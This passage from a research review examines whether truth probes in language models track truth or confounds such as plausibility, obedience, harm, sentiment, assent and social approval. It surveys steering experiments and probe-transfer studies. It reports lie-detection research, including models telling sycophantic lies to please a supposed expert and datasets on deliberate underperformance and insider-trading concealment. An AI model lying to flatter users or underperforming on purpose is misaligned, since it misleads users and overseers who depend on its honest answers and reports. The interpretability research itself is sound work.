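Plausibility is a problem for some probes but not others. Both versions trained on true and false statements handled it almost perfectly. Their training data included negated statements, where likely wording and truth often conflict, as Marks and Tegmark had found. Probes trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest did much worse.

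Obedience is a far more general problem. On the compliance test, eight of the nine earlier versions scored below 0.4. The ninth scored 0.956, but it had ranked most of the characters' original lies above the true answers, so its high score here seems to come from a reversed sign rather than a robust truth direction. Truth probes may pick up obedience because chat models learn honesty as one of many instructions, so a lie usually also breaks a rule.

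The new probe's training data contained the same kinds of statement, plus questions for which the prompt demanded a wrong answer. Its perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are unsurprising, because the data deliberately separated both from truth. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, because the data contained no characters. Von Klinski and colleagues still expect other confounds. In Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three special sets but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

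### Harmful content

Falsehoods about groups of people are often insulting too, so a probe meant to detect falsity can detect harm instead. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) applied contrast-consistent search to matched pairs of statements in 16 models. One pair contains the harmful statement "Women are too emotional to lead" and the safe statement "Women are effective leaders in many fields". In other pairs, the two statements differ only by the word "not".

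They measured how well the probe separated safe from harmful statements and how often its outputs were contradictory. Their contradiction index estimates the chance that the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. If the probe gives the safe statement 0.92 and the harmful one 0.14, the index is 0.92 × 0.14 + 0.08 × 0.86 = 0.20.

In models with at least 2 billion parameters, accuracy exceeded 62.5 per cent in about half the layers and reached 75 per cent in 28 per cent of them. In smaller models, only 1.6 per cent of layers reached 75 per cent. As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed the contradiction index by 0.32 on average, whereas switching between the two ways of writing the pairs changed it by 0.07. The probes were therefore responding to the meaning of "not" and not just to an extra word.

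This control does not resolve the main ambiguity, which is whether the probe detects truth, harmlessness or social approval. A high score is taken to mean belief, and safe statements are expected to score high, so a probe for any of the three could produce the same result. Separating them would require testing true statements that someone could misuse, such as the lethal dose of a medicine, and harmless false ones, such as "Penguins live at the North Pole."

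### Sentiment

Sentiment could confound truth probes in at least two ways. First, models may respond to falsehoods in a more negative tone. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) reports that replies to unconfirmed false headlines expressed more fear, more anger and less sense of control than replies to unconfirmed true ones. A probe run while the model prepares its reply could pick up that tone. Second, the probe's training prompts can be unbalanced in sentiment, since "dishonest" is a more unpleasant word than "honest". Statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary carry much less of this risk, because their wording is neutral whether they are true or false.

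No published study appears to have tested a truth probe on statements that vary truth and valence independently. Lu and colleagues took a valence axis from 80 emotive words and a truth axis from a separate task about the order of letters. The stress test had no sentiment condition either. There is therefore no direct evidence that sentiment caused any of the failures above. In contrast, negation alone lowered one probe's score from 0.981 to 0.079, and conflicts with an instruction pushed most of the others far below chance. Sentiment may still contribute, particularly where falsehood, harm and rule-breaking occur together, but its effect can't yet be quantified.

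A suitable test needs all four combinations. Two sets of examples:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Pleasant** | "Smallpox has been wiped out." "Apollo 11's crew came home safely." | "Malaria has been wiped out." "The 1986 Challenger crew came home safely." |
| **Unpleasant** | "Malaria still kills people." "The 1986 Challenger crew died on the mission." | "Smallpox still kills people." "Apollo 11's crew died on the mission." |

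Each subject and each ending appears once in a true statement and once in a false one, so no single word predicts whether a statement is true. The ending sets the tone, and the statement is true if the ending matches the subject. None of the sentences contains "not". Researchers would need many more topics, and would have to check that the model knows the facts and that the true statements aren't also the more likely ones.

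They could then train a probe on neutral statements and average its scores in each cell. Write PT for the average of pleasant truths, UF for that of unpleasant falsehoods, and so on. The contributions are

truth = (PT + UT − PF − UF)/4

valence = (PT + PF − UT − UF)/4

interaction = (PT + UF − UT − PF)/4.

For the confounded probe (2, 2.4) in the earlier two-axis example, the average scores are 6.8 for pleasant truths, −2.8 for unpleasant truths, 2.8 for pleasant falsehoods and −6.8 for unpleasant falsehoods. Truth contributes ±2 to these scores, valence contributes ±4.8, and their interaction contributes nothing. Without noise, the probe would have an AUROC of 0 on the hardest comparison, between unpleasant truths and pleasant falsehoods.

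The interaction between truth and valence matters because a similar interaction between truth and negation made negation so damaging to probes. If a model represents truth differently in pleasant and unpleasant statements, the truth directions from the two rows of the table will differ, as they did for plain and negated statements. A probe trained on good news could then fail on bad news, even if valence alone added nothing to its score.

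## Do truth and goodness share one axis of judgment?

Truth probes can fail for many reasons unrelated to valence, but Lu, Song and Wang make a more direct case that models combine truth and valence. In eight chat models, they found a direction, which they call the *valence-assent axis*, that changes answers to questions about values, the tone of headlines and plain facts. Their experiments are good evidence that these judgements depend on a shared signal, but that signal may represent the model's endorsement of a claim rather than the claim's truth.

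### Finding the axis

The experiments began with 175 value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option," covering 40 topics. The main model was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers. The team used one prompt to have it answer A if it supported a statement and B if it opposed it, and another to have it rate the statement from 0 (complete opposition) to 9 (complete support). They computed the axis from 134 of the statements, chosen so that the model supported about as many as it opposed.

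They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, just before the model answers, and applied principal component analysis at every layer. They named the first component the judgement axis and oriented it so that supported statements score high.

The correlation between this component and the model's answer increased with depth, but the team wanted a layer where the component's direction did not depend on the answer format. They therefore compared the component from the A/B prompts with the one from the rating prompts. The two were most similar at layer 28, with a correlation of 0.761. At that layer, the component explained 26.3 per cent of the variance in the activations, and its scores correlated at 0.892 with the model's choices. No other component had a correlation above 0.3.

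### Steering and comparison axes

Lu and colleagues then steered the model along this axis at layer 28. They used only the range of steering strengths in which average support for the value statements rose steadily, and rescaled that range to run from −1 to 1. This choice guarantees an effect on the value statements, so the other tasks are more informative.

In one experiment, the model judged whether 175 news headlines were positive or negative. Steering towards support made its judgements more positive, whether it answered M or N or gave a rating from 0 to 9. In another, it chose between two words after a meaningless string of Xs. Steering made it favour the positive word in pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect", with a fitted slope of 0.795. For neutral pairs such as "banana" and "apple", the slope was 0.03, not significantly different from zero.

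The team then computed two comparison axes, again using the first principal component. For the valence axis, the model classified 80 evaluative words as "Positive" or "Negative". For the truth axis, it judged 100 statements such as "'a' comes before 'b' in alphabetical order" as "right" or "wrong". The words' scores on the judgement and valence axes correlated at 0.964. Scores on the judgement and truth axes correlated at 0.995 for the alphabetical-order statements and 0.988 for simple sums.

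The other seven models were four more sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, plus Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Steering significantly changed value and sentiment judgements in all seven.

### Arguing for a false answer

Steering also changed how the models reasoned. In one task, the model had to explain whether "ice" comes before "house" in alphabetical order and then answer "right" or "wrong". Steering towards support pushes the model towards "right", which is incorrect here but would be correct for a true statement. Lu and colleagues therefore reversed the sign of the steering strength for false statements and called the result *alignment pressure*. In the 14B model, each increase of 0.1 in this pressure roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer. On 30 yes-or-no questions from TruthfulQA, the same increase multiplied the odds by about 1.8.

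Another model, DeepSeek R1, graded whether the facts in the reasoning were correct and whether the answer followed from them. When steered towards a false answer, models often invented a false reason for it, for example that "i" comes before "h" in the alphabet. The team calls this a *coherent hallucination* and the general effect the *subordination of reasoning*. Steering can also change which true facts a model mentions. Asked whether toads are frogs, the 14B model stressed the differences between them when steered towards "no" and their shared classification when steered towards "yes".

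However, steering often changed the answer without changing the argument. Without steering, the 14B model correctly reasoned that "house" comes before "ice" and answered "wrong". At a steering strength of 0.8, it gave the same reason but answered "right". When asked whether more than 20 per cent of Americans have passports and steered slightly towards "no", it wrote that about 43 per cent of American adults had one and that this was well above 20 per cent, but then answered "No".

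These contradictions are not rare. In the alphabetical task, full steering against the truth, compared with no steering, multiplied the odds of a coherent hallucination relative to sound reasoning by about 11, and the odds of correct reasoning followed by a contradictory answer by about 8.

The effect also doesn't require an axis that combines truth with goodness. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) computed a simpler direction for each of four tasks. Each direction was the average activation just before a model began to reason on questions it went on to answer "yes", minus the same average for questions it answered "no". Steering along this direction often reversed the answer. The models then supported the new answer with false premises, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, or drew conclusions that didn't follow from true ones.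 A signal for the coming answer is therefore enough to produce this kind of reasoning. That signal could be the same as the valence-assent axis, but no published work appears to compare the two.

### Why a correlation of 0.995 can mislead

The correlations of 0.964 and 0.995 compare the scores of particular words and statements. They don't measure the angle between the axes. Write u for the truth axis, w for the judgement axis and c for the cosine between them, with both vectors of length 1. Then

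w = c·u + √(1 − c²)·q,

where q is perpendicular to u. Because u is the first principal component of the letter statements, their scores along u and q are uncorrelated. If those scores have standard deviations σ and s, the correlation between scores along w and u is

r = cσ / √(c²σ² + (1 − c²)s²).

When the statements vary much more along u than along q, r is close to 1 even if the angle between the axes is large. The supplement to Lu's paper gives the similarity between the truth and judgement vectors as 0.640. If this is a cosine, the formula gives r = 0.995 when s is about 8 per cent of σ. With the same ratio of s to σ, a cosine of only 0.3 would still give r = 0.97. Such a small spread along q is plausible for the letter statements, since they are nearly identical apart from the letters and the answer they call for.

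The similarity between the valence and judgement vectors was 0.556. Across the eight models, the similarity ranged from 0.327 to 0.684 for valence and from 0.382 to 0.804 for truth. In the 14B model, the vectors from the value task's two answer formats had a similarity of only 0.761, which gives a rough ceiling for these comparisons.

By that standard, the overlap is partial but substantial. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) offers another comparison, using directions for whether a model is being tested. With the prompt wording fixed, directions from separate halves of the data had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different wordings had a cosine of about 0.37, although they were meant to represent the same concept. Similarities of 0.56 and 0.64 between different tasks are therefore high, and the axes probably share something. But all the prompts behind these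 axes ask for a favourable or unfavourable verdict, so the shared part may be the verdict.

### A shared verdict is not a shared representation

A model could represent the truth of a statement along one direction, t, and its pleasantness along a perpendicular direction, v. At the last token of the prompt, it would compute a verdict along a third direction, y, based on t for questions about facts and on v for questions about tone. Later layers would turn the verdict into whatever word, letter or number the prompt requires.

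In such a model, y could be the leading component in both tasks, so the "truth axis" and the "valence axis" would look alike. Steering along y would change both factual answers and sentiment ratings, while steering along t as the model reads the statement would change only the factual answers. The model would use the same verdict signal in both tasks without having a shared representation of truth and value. The same ambiguity affects the idea that models evaluate moral and other norms through one pathway.

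The steering results fit both possibilities, because Lu and colleagues always steered along an axis that came from verdicts. They describe the axis as a control signal for assent, which is close to a shared verdict signal. They predict that it should have little effect on a direct calculation such as 3 + 8, where the model has nothing to endorse. If they are right, it is misleading to say that the axis represents what is true.

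### Could the axis just encode the answer words?

An even simpler possibility is that the axis represents *response polarity*, whether the model is about to give a positive or a negative answer. "Right" and "wrong" are valenced words, and "Positive" and "Negative" are more obviously so. The evaluative word list also mixes truth with valence, since a quarter of its 80 pairs concern knowledge, such as "true" and "false" or "accurate" and "inaccurate". A correlation with the valence axis is therefore partly a correlation with words about truth.

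Several controls rule out the simplest versions of this explanation. Steering along the axis also changed answers given as M or N and as numbers, so the axis is not just a preference for the letter A, which always meant support in the A/B prompt. The team varied the order of the words in the preference task, so a preference for whichever option comes first is unlikely too. When the model wrote freely about 30 debatable statements, such as "Aliens have visited Earth," with no prescribed answer words, stronger steering moved both its reasoning and its conclusions from opposition towards support.

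The neutral word pairs are a weaker control. Neither word in a pair like "banana" and "apple" is positive, so the order of subtraction is arbitrary. If steering strongly favoured the first word in some pairs and the second in others, the average slope could still be close to zero. The result shows that steering had no consistent effect across the 20 neutral pairs, but it may have affected individual choices.

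The main gap is that no prompt reversed the meaning of the answers, for example by making "wrong" the correct response to a true statement. The wording of the options influences models' answers. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), changing the options for English questions from A and B to "yes" and "no" raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203 per cent. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* also found that value and sentiment judgements differed between binary answers and numerical ratings.

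Jang and colleagues did reverse the meanings of "Yes" and "No", using five of the same eight models. They computed a direction by taking the difference between mean activations for correct and incorrect answers while the model judged them under an ordinary yes-or-no question. Halfway through the layers, this direction separated correct from incorrect answers almost as well when "No" meant "correct" (AUROC 0.781) as it did under the ordinary question (0.786). At nine-tenths of the depth, the AUROC was 0.648 with the meanings reversed and 0.813 under the ordinary question. Layer 28 of the 14B model is at about 60 per cent of the depth, so its activations may not yet be tied to a particular answer word.

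They also steered along this direction at an intermediate layer. Each unit of steering increased the log-odds of the answer meaning "correct" by 1.30 when that answer was A and by 0.46 when it was B. If the direction had only favoured the letter A, steering would have lowered the log-odds when the answer was B. These results make assent a more likely explanation than response polarity, although they concern a direction for correctness, not Lu's axis.

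### When the model's answer is wrong

Lu and colleagues also tested whether scores along the judgement axis predicted the models' own answers to the letter-order questions or the correct ones:

| Model | AUROC for the model's answers | AUROC for the correct answers | Accuracy of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.999 | 0.719 | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.000 | 0.887 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.986 | 0.916 | 71% |
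| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.969 | 0.748 | 69% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.000 | 0.706 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.000 | 0.990 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.978 | 0.961 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.938 | 0.999 | 78% |

In seven of the eight models, the axis predicted the model's own answers better than the correct ones. The gap was generally larger in the smaller models, which suggests that the axis represents what the model accepts rather than what is true. The strong correlation with truth in the 14B model is weak evidence by itself that the axis represents truth, because that model answered 92 per cent of the questions correctly, which makes what it accepts hard to separate from what is true.

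The figures for Mistral and Gemma need careful interpretation. Mistral's scores separated its "right" answers perfectly from its "wrong" ones and ranked true statements above false ones fairly well, yet its accuracy was close to chance. It most likely gave the same answer to almost every statement. In that case, its axis would contain useful information about truth, but the threshold between its two answers would be badly placed.

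In the 72B model, the axis ranked statements almost perfectly by truth even though 22 per cent of the model's answers were wrong. A badly placed threshold can't explain this, because the scores would then still separate the model's own answers perfectly. The axis therefore carried information about correctness that the answers didn't always reflect. This is evidence against response polarity, and it means the axis can't be defined simply as a prediction of what the model will say.

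All eight models had received further training to follow instructions. Lu and colleagues suspect that the axis emerges earlier, from text that links truth, value and agreement, but they tested no base models. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives reason to expect that base models differ. It compared base models with their further-trained versions on true and false statements, with and without negation. Probes classified truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models did not use this information in their answers, a problem that further training fixed.

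By the middle layers, swapping activations between versions of a model transferred this repair only when done at the tokens after the statement. Lu's axis comes from the last of those tokens, so further training may have shaped it. Testing base models that represent truth but answer badly could show whether the axis tracks truth or the model's answer.

### Related findings

There appears to be no independent replication of the valence-assent axis and no published reply to it. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) reports a possibly related direction in Qwen3-8B. The direction distinguishes high from low stated confidence and correct from corrupted code, and steering towards its high end suppresses self-correction. "Value" here means how likely the model's current approach is to succeed, so the finding supports a general signal for things going well, not a link between truth and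 moral goodness.

Other evidence suggests that language models do not use a single signal for everything favourable. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) built conversations in which a user makes a true or false claim and the model agrees or disagrees, with or without flattering the user. In Qwen3-30B, the direction for flattery had a cosine below 0.2 with the directions for agreement at every layer. The cosine between the directions for agreeing with true claims and agreeing with false ones fell from about 0.99 in the early layers to about 0.07 by layer 25. Steering flattery or either kind of agreement had little effect on the other two behaviours.

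A model can therefore separate praise from agreement, and agreement from correctness. This makes it less likely that one axis controls every kind of positive response. It doesn't refute the findings about the valence-assent axis, because flattering a user is different from judging that something is good.

### Separating truth from assent

The most useful test would be to read the axis while a model processes statements it hasn't been asked to judge. The closest evidence comes from Poulis and colleagues, who trained probes with and without the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two sets of probes were almost perpendicular. At some layers, probes trained on bare statements also performed much worse once the question was present. Ending both prompts with a full stop gave consistent results, so the difference did not come from the last token.

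This suggests that reading a true statement and judging it to be true involve different directions, but Jang and colleagues found some continuity. They computed one direction at the end of a proposed answer, before any question about the answer. It had an AUROC of 0.741 at that point and 0.730 just before the verdict. A direction computed just before the verdict had an AUROC of 0.818 at that later point. Part of the earlier signal therefore seems to remain when the model makes its judgement.

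To test Lu's axis directly, researchers could compute it as before and then score bare statements at their final full stop. A truth direction trained on other bare statements would show how well any direction can do there. Two further conditions would separate assent from truth and from response polarity:

| Condition | If the axis represents truth | If it represents assent | If it represents response polarity |
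|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads statements without a question | True statements score higher | Little or no difference | Little or no difference |
| The model follows an instruction to endorse a statement it knows is false | Low score | High score | High score |
| The model correctly answers "no" when asked whether a true statement is false | High score | High score | Low score |

The bare statements should also include pleasant and unpleasant examples of both truths and falsehoods. If pleasant statements scored higher whether or not they were true, the axis would represent valence even without a verdict.

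Finally, researchers could steer a model along a truth direction extracted from bare statements, applying it at a headline's tokens, and then ask the model to rate the headline's tone. If truth and valence share a representation, the ratings should change more than they do after an equally disruptive push in a random direction. If they share only a verdict signal, steering along the truth direction should change the model's factual judgements but barely change its tone ratings.

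## Does a factual truth probe also read moral rightness?

Lu and colleagues compared axes from prompts that asked the model for a verdict. In February 2026, Ying and colleagues instead trained probes on factual claims and tested whether they also sorted moral ones, as part of a larger study of how widely a truth direction applies. The probes transferred well to the moral items. Whether they detected moral rightness depends on what the labels on those items meant.

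### Five kinds of truth

The main model was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For four of the five claim types, Gemini 3 Pro wrote true claims and then a false version of each by adding "not", changing a quantity or swapping a detail. The researchers removed poor examples by hand, which left about 1,200 claims per type, half of them true.

| Type | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | "A triangle is a polygon with three sides and three angles." | The same sentence with "four" for "three" |
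| Empirical | "Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes." | "Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes." |
| Logical | "99 < 100." | "99 < 90." |
| Fictional | "Peter Pan can fly." | "Peter Pan cannot fly." |

The fifth type, *ethical truth*, consists of 4,000 short descriptions of acts from ETHICS, a dataset introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). Ying and colleagues describe the positive examples as behaviour that people generally recognise as ethical, such as "I told the jury the correct information".

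Ying and colleagues averaged the activations over the model's reply at layer 33 and trained a logistic-regression probe on each of the five types. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples of its own type. They describe transfer among all five types, including between factual and ethical in both directions, as effective, and in one place call it perfect. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern.

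These results come from favourable settings, because the researchers chose the layer, the kind of probe and the averaging method that gave the best transfer between types. A single layer also can't suit every type equally. Poulis and colleagues found that the layer where true and false statements separated best, measured by the ratio of between-group to within-group variance, differed from task to task.

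If the labels on the ethical items mark acceptable and unacceptable acts, a probe trained only on facts can separate the two. Truth and rightness would then share a component that a linear probe can detect. The probe's training data is very unlikely to have created this link, since claims about triangles and chromosomes have no moral content.

### Rightness of the act or truth of the verdict

The prompts allow a different interpretation. For the ethical items, the user's message describes an act and the model's reply is either "This is wrong." or "This is not wrong." The activations come from the reply, so the probe reads a verdict on the act. What the result means depends on how the researchers matched verdicts to acts, which the paper doesn't specify.

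The ethical probe's good transfer to facts makes it less likely that every act was paired with its correct verdict. Under that design, transfer from facts would be evidence of a component shared with rightness. But the positive examples would be the acceptable acts, all followed by "This is not wrong," so a probe trained on these items could succeed just by detecting "not". Such a probe would tend to rank false factual claims above true ones, because Gemini produced many of the false ones by adding that word.

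A test could also include incorrect verdicts and label each example by whether its verdict is correct. *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* (2023) quotes a pair of acts from ETHICS in which someone paints a room red, once with Alex's favourite paint and once with Alex's blood. The verdict "This is wrong." would make the paint example negative and the blood example positive. If good and bad acts were equally common among the positive examples, a probe that read only the act's rightness would score 0.5. Good transfer would mean a factual probe can recognise correct moral claims, including correct claims that something is terrible.

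The study is therefore better evidence that models represent correct moral claims somewhat like true factual ones than that they represent goodness like truth.

### What erasure leaves of ethics

Training one probe that works on every dataset doesn't show that the types of claim share anything. If factual claims varied only along the first coordinate and moral claims only along the second, the probe (1, 1) would classify both. Transfer is a harder test, because a probe trained only on factual claims would be (1, 0) and would perform at chance on moral claims.

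Ying and colleagues used two kinds of erasure to separate the shared part from the rest. They first ran iterative nullspace projection on all types and the lying datasets together, which gave five orthogonal general directions. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on lies about insider trading. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of datasets, and finally trained probes on each type separately. The main text lists 14 shared directions removed before this last step, but the appendix lists 21 or 22.

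With the common part removed, the remaining directions still classified their own type accurately, but most were near chance on the others. The other types were still readable, since their own probes worked on them, so lost information doesn't explain the failures. The ethical items therefore still differ in a way that a probe can detect but that helps little in classifying facts. The experiment doesn't identify this difference, which could be the rightness of the act, its tone, or something about the fixed wording of the verdict.

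In the second experiment, they used LEACE to erase one type at a time and then trained new probes. Probes for the erased type fell to chance, while probes for the other types did as well on their own data as before. Some probes still transferred to several other types but failed completely on the rest, depending on both the type they were trained on and the type erased.

To summarise this pattern, the researchers assumed that each group c of types shares a subspace, and that a probe trained on type A relies on it by an amount w_{A,c}. The probe's performance on type B, measured above chance, is then

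P(A, B) ≈ Σ w_{A,c}, summed over all groups c that contain both A and B.

Erasing truth type E deletes every term whose group includes E. In the best fit, the largest subspaces belonged to groups of three to six types, rather than to single types or all types together. One such group contained ethical, definitional and logical truth. Pleasantness probably doesn't unite that group, since definitions and inequalities have hardly any emotional tone.

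However, the exact groups deserve little weight. The model assumes that erasing a type deletes everything it shares with others, but for a two-valued label LEACE removes only one dimension and can leave part of a shared subspace in place. Types whose performance is unchanged may also still overlap heavily with the erased one, just as truth may overlap heavily with valence even when a truth probe survives the erasure of valence.

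### Lies that the probes miss

If factual probes detect moral wrongness in general, they should also detect dishonest replies. The probes transferred to some existing tests in which a model lies for a purpose, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming. But their AUROC was only about 0.55 on two new datasets designed to be harder.

The first contains *sycophantic* lies, which the model tells to agree with a user. The researchers recorded the model's answers to science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a note from a supposed expert who favoured a particular option. A reply counted as a lie if the model switched to the expert's answer. Llama-3.3-70B did this 8.5 per cent of the time, and more often when it had been unsure. Uncertainty alone probably doesn't explain the probes' failure, since results were similar for cases where the model's original answer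 was correct.

In the second dataset, the user asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. True statements break this instruction, so they count as lies. A probe that detected only literal truth would have an AUROC near 0, and one that detected only whether the model followed the instruction would score near 1. A score of about 0.55 means the two signals roughly cancel or the probe picks up little of either. Probes trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on the ordinary types of truth, so they had partly learned truth with its sign reversed.

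The sycophancy result is modest evidence that truth probes don't respond to badness in general. Telling an expert what he wants to hear is dishonest, yet the probes barely respond to it. Alternatively, the model may not represent its own flattery as wrong.

Chat training seems to widen this gap. Probes trained on the four non-ethical types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both the 70B and the 8B Llama model. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B. Two Qwen models showed the same change only when the researchers regularised the probes more strongly. The comparison left out the ethical items, so it does not show whether chat training moves moral claims closer to factual ones or further away.

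Models may still represent the user's mistake even though the probe failed to transfer. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ranked attention heads in 12 models by how strongly they respond to false statements, and separately by how strongly they respond to a user's false belief. Typically, about two-thirds of the top heads were the same in both rankings. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28 to 81 per cent but barely changed factual accuracy (69 to 70 per cent). Pandey took readings at the last token of the prompt, before the model replied, whereas Ying and colleagues averaged over the reply. A signal that the user is wrong could be present at the end of the prompt and much weaker during the reply.

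Pandey also tested agreement with contested opinions, which have no factual answer. Many of the same heads were involved, but the direction they wrote was almost perpendicular to the one for factual error, with an absolute cosine below 0.14. This is a reason to doubt that moral agreement in general lies along the truth direction. The ethical items in Ying's study are different because nearly everyone agrees on them.

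### Steering with general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues also tested whether these directions affect a model's answers. They steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 15 while it considered 1,024 factual questions, each with the correct answer and a wrong one of the same kind, such as another person's name. The measure was the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer).

Directions specific to one dataset raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 1.05. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, which multiplies the odds by about 0.93. Where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, the dataset-specific directions raised the difference by about 0.10 and the general direction lowered it by about 0.11. The dataset-specific directions mainly made the wrong answer less likely, while the general direction made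 both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

One explanation is that the general direction is a sum of specific ones, like the probe (1, 1), and that the model uses only the parts. Another is that the general direction includes sycophancy, which is irrelevant to these questions. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. The effects are small, and the paper reports no control with random directions. The experiment also measured only factual answers, so it does not test whether truth and morality are causally entangled.

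### Truth, social approval or plausibility

The shared component could be truth in a broad sense that includes correct moral claims. This would explain why transfer works both ways and why it reaches types with so little in common. It also fits the overlap between true and false examples along the directions in which activations varied most. The probes read truth from directions with less variance, whereas Lu's valence-assent axis was the leading component of activations when models were prompted for a verdict.

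Social approval would explain the result almost as well. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* kept only scenarios on which people largely agreed, and treats "I broke into a building" as wrong although a firefighter might have good reason to do it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) notes that English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote the short scenarios. *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* tested GPT-4 on them with a prompt that asked what a typical American would think. The factual claims also favor widely accepted views, since Gemini was asked for widely known and uncontroversial facts for the empirical claims. A probe that detects whether most people would agree with a statement could therefore do well on both the scenarios and the factual claims.

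Valence is a weaker explanation. Claims about chromosomes vary little in tone, so a probe trained on the tone of acts shouldn't transfer well to them. Valence might still help a factual probe transfer to ethical examples, if the model's truth and valence directions overlap and the ethical labels separate good acts from bad ones.

It is harder to rule out that the probes detect plausibility instead of truth. "Berlin is the capital of France" is both false and unlikely text, and when an act is obviously wrong, the correct moral verdict is also the more likely reply. True statements containing "not" in the training data may have kept some of von Klinski's probes from relying on plausibility, but in Ying's data "not" mostly makes a statement both false and less likely.

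### A control that would tell them apart

The most informative control would give each act both verdicts and include unpleasant acts that are right and pleasant ones that are wrong. A factual probe's scores on these items would depend on what it reads:

| Act | Verdict | Truth of the verdict | Acceptability of the act | Valence of the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I told my neighbour that his dog had died." | Not wrong | High | High | Low |
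| The same act | Wrong | Low | High | Low |
| "I enjoyed a lovely dinner and slipped out without paying." | Wrong | High | Low | High |
| The same act | Not wrong | Low | Low | High |

A probe that read truth would have an AUROC near 1 for whether the verdict is correct and 0.5 for whether the act is acceptable. These values would be swapped for a probe that read the act's acceptability. Half of the verdicts should use "right" and "not right", so that neither "not" nor the unpleasant word "wrong" predicts the label.

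Correct verdicts would still be more likely and more popular than incorrect ones. Researchers could separate truth from plausibility by preceding each item with examples that reward incorrect verdicts, as von Klinski and colleagues did for facts. They could separate truth from social approval by using common misconceptions as the factual items and, as the moral items, acts that the model labels wrong but everyone in the story approves of.

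A first check on sentiment would need no new data. For *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026), three of the same researchers trained probes on film and product reviews at the same layer of the same model. They compared these with probes for other language tasks, such as sorting news by topic, but not with the truth probes. Running the factual probes on the reviews, and the review probes on the ethical items, would show how much of the transfer could be due to sentiment.

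## Is moral goodness represented apart from other kinds of goodness?

People call deeds, sentences and watches "good", but they rarely confuse the three kinds of goodness. Two studies from 2026 tested whether language models also keep them apart. Cho and colleagues found that moral value distorts many models' ratings of grammar and price, which they call *value entanglement*. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, found that models can distinguish moral standards from other kinds but use the same internal components to judge by all of them. These results are compatible if models represent which standard applies separately from whether something meets it.

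### Crossing morality with grammar and price

Cho and colleagues wrote 17 sentences about acts ranging from donating a kidney to attacking a crowded venue. They made four versions of each, from flawless to full of grammatical errors, so that good and bad acts appear equally often at each level of grammatical quality. A second set of 68 sentences keeps the grammar correct and adds an irrelevant object at one of four price levels. In the kidney sentence, for example, a nurse might wear a $25 Casio watch or a $7,500 Omega.

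Some native English speakers rated the first set for morality and others rated it for grammar, on a scale from −10 to 10, with 41 ratings per sentence. They gave "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes" 8.66 for morality and −7.00 for grammar. Across the set, the two ratings correlated at only 0.05. For the second set, the researchers used retail prices as the correct answers.

They then asked more than 30 models for the same ratings. The table gives correlations for eight of them. A model whose other ratings were unaffected by morality would have correlations close to zero in the first and third columns.

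| Model | Grammar ratings with human moral ratings | Grammar ratings with human grammar ratings | Price ratings with the model's moral ratings | Price ratings with actual price (log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
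| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.07 | 0.96 | −0.03 | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

Qwen2.5-7B gave a grammar score of −3.77 to the error-free sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult". It gave 9.29 to a sentence with an error, which begins "I used my retirement saving to fund clean water projects" and should say "savings".

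Morality distorted the models' ratings of grammar and price, but not the reverse. The models' moral ratings correlated with human moral ratings at 0.91 or more, and hardly at all with grammar or price.

### Rare wording, missing knowledge and pleasantness

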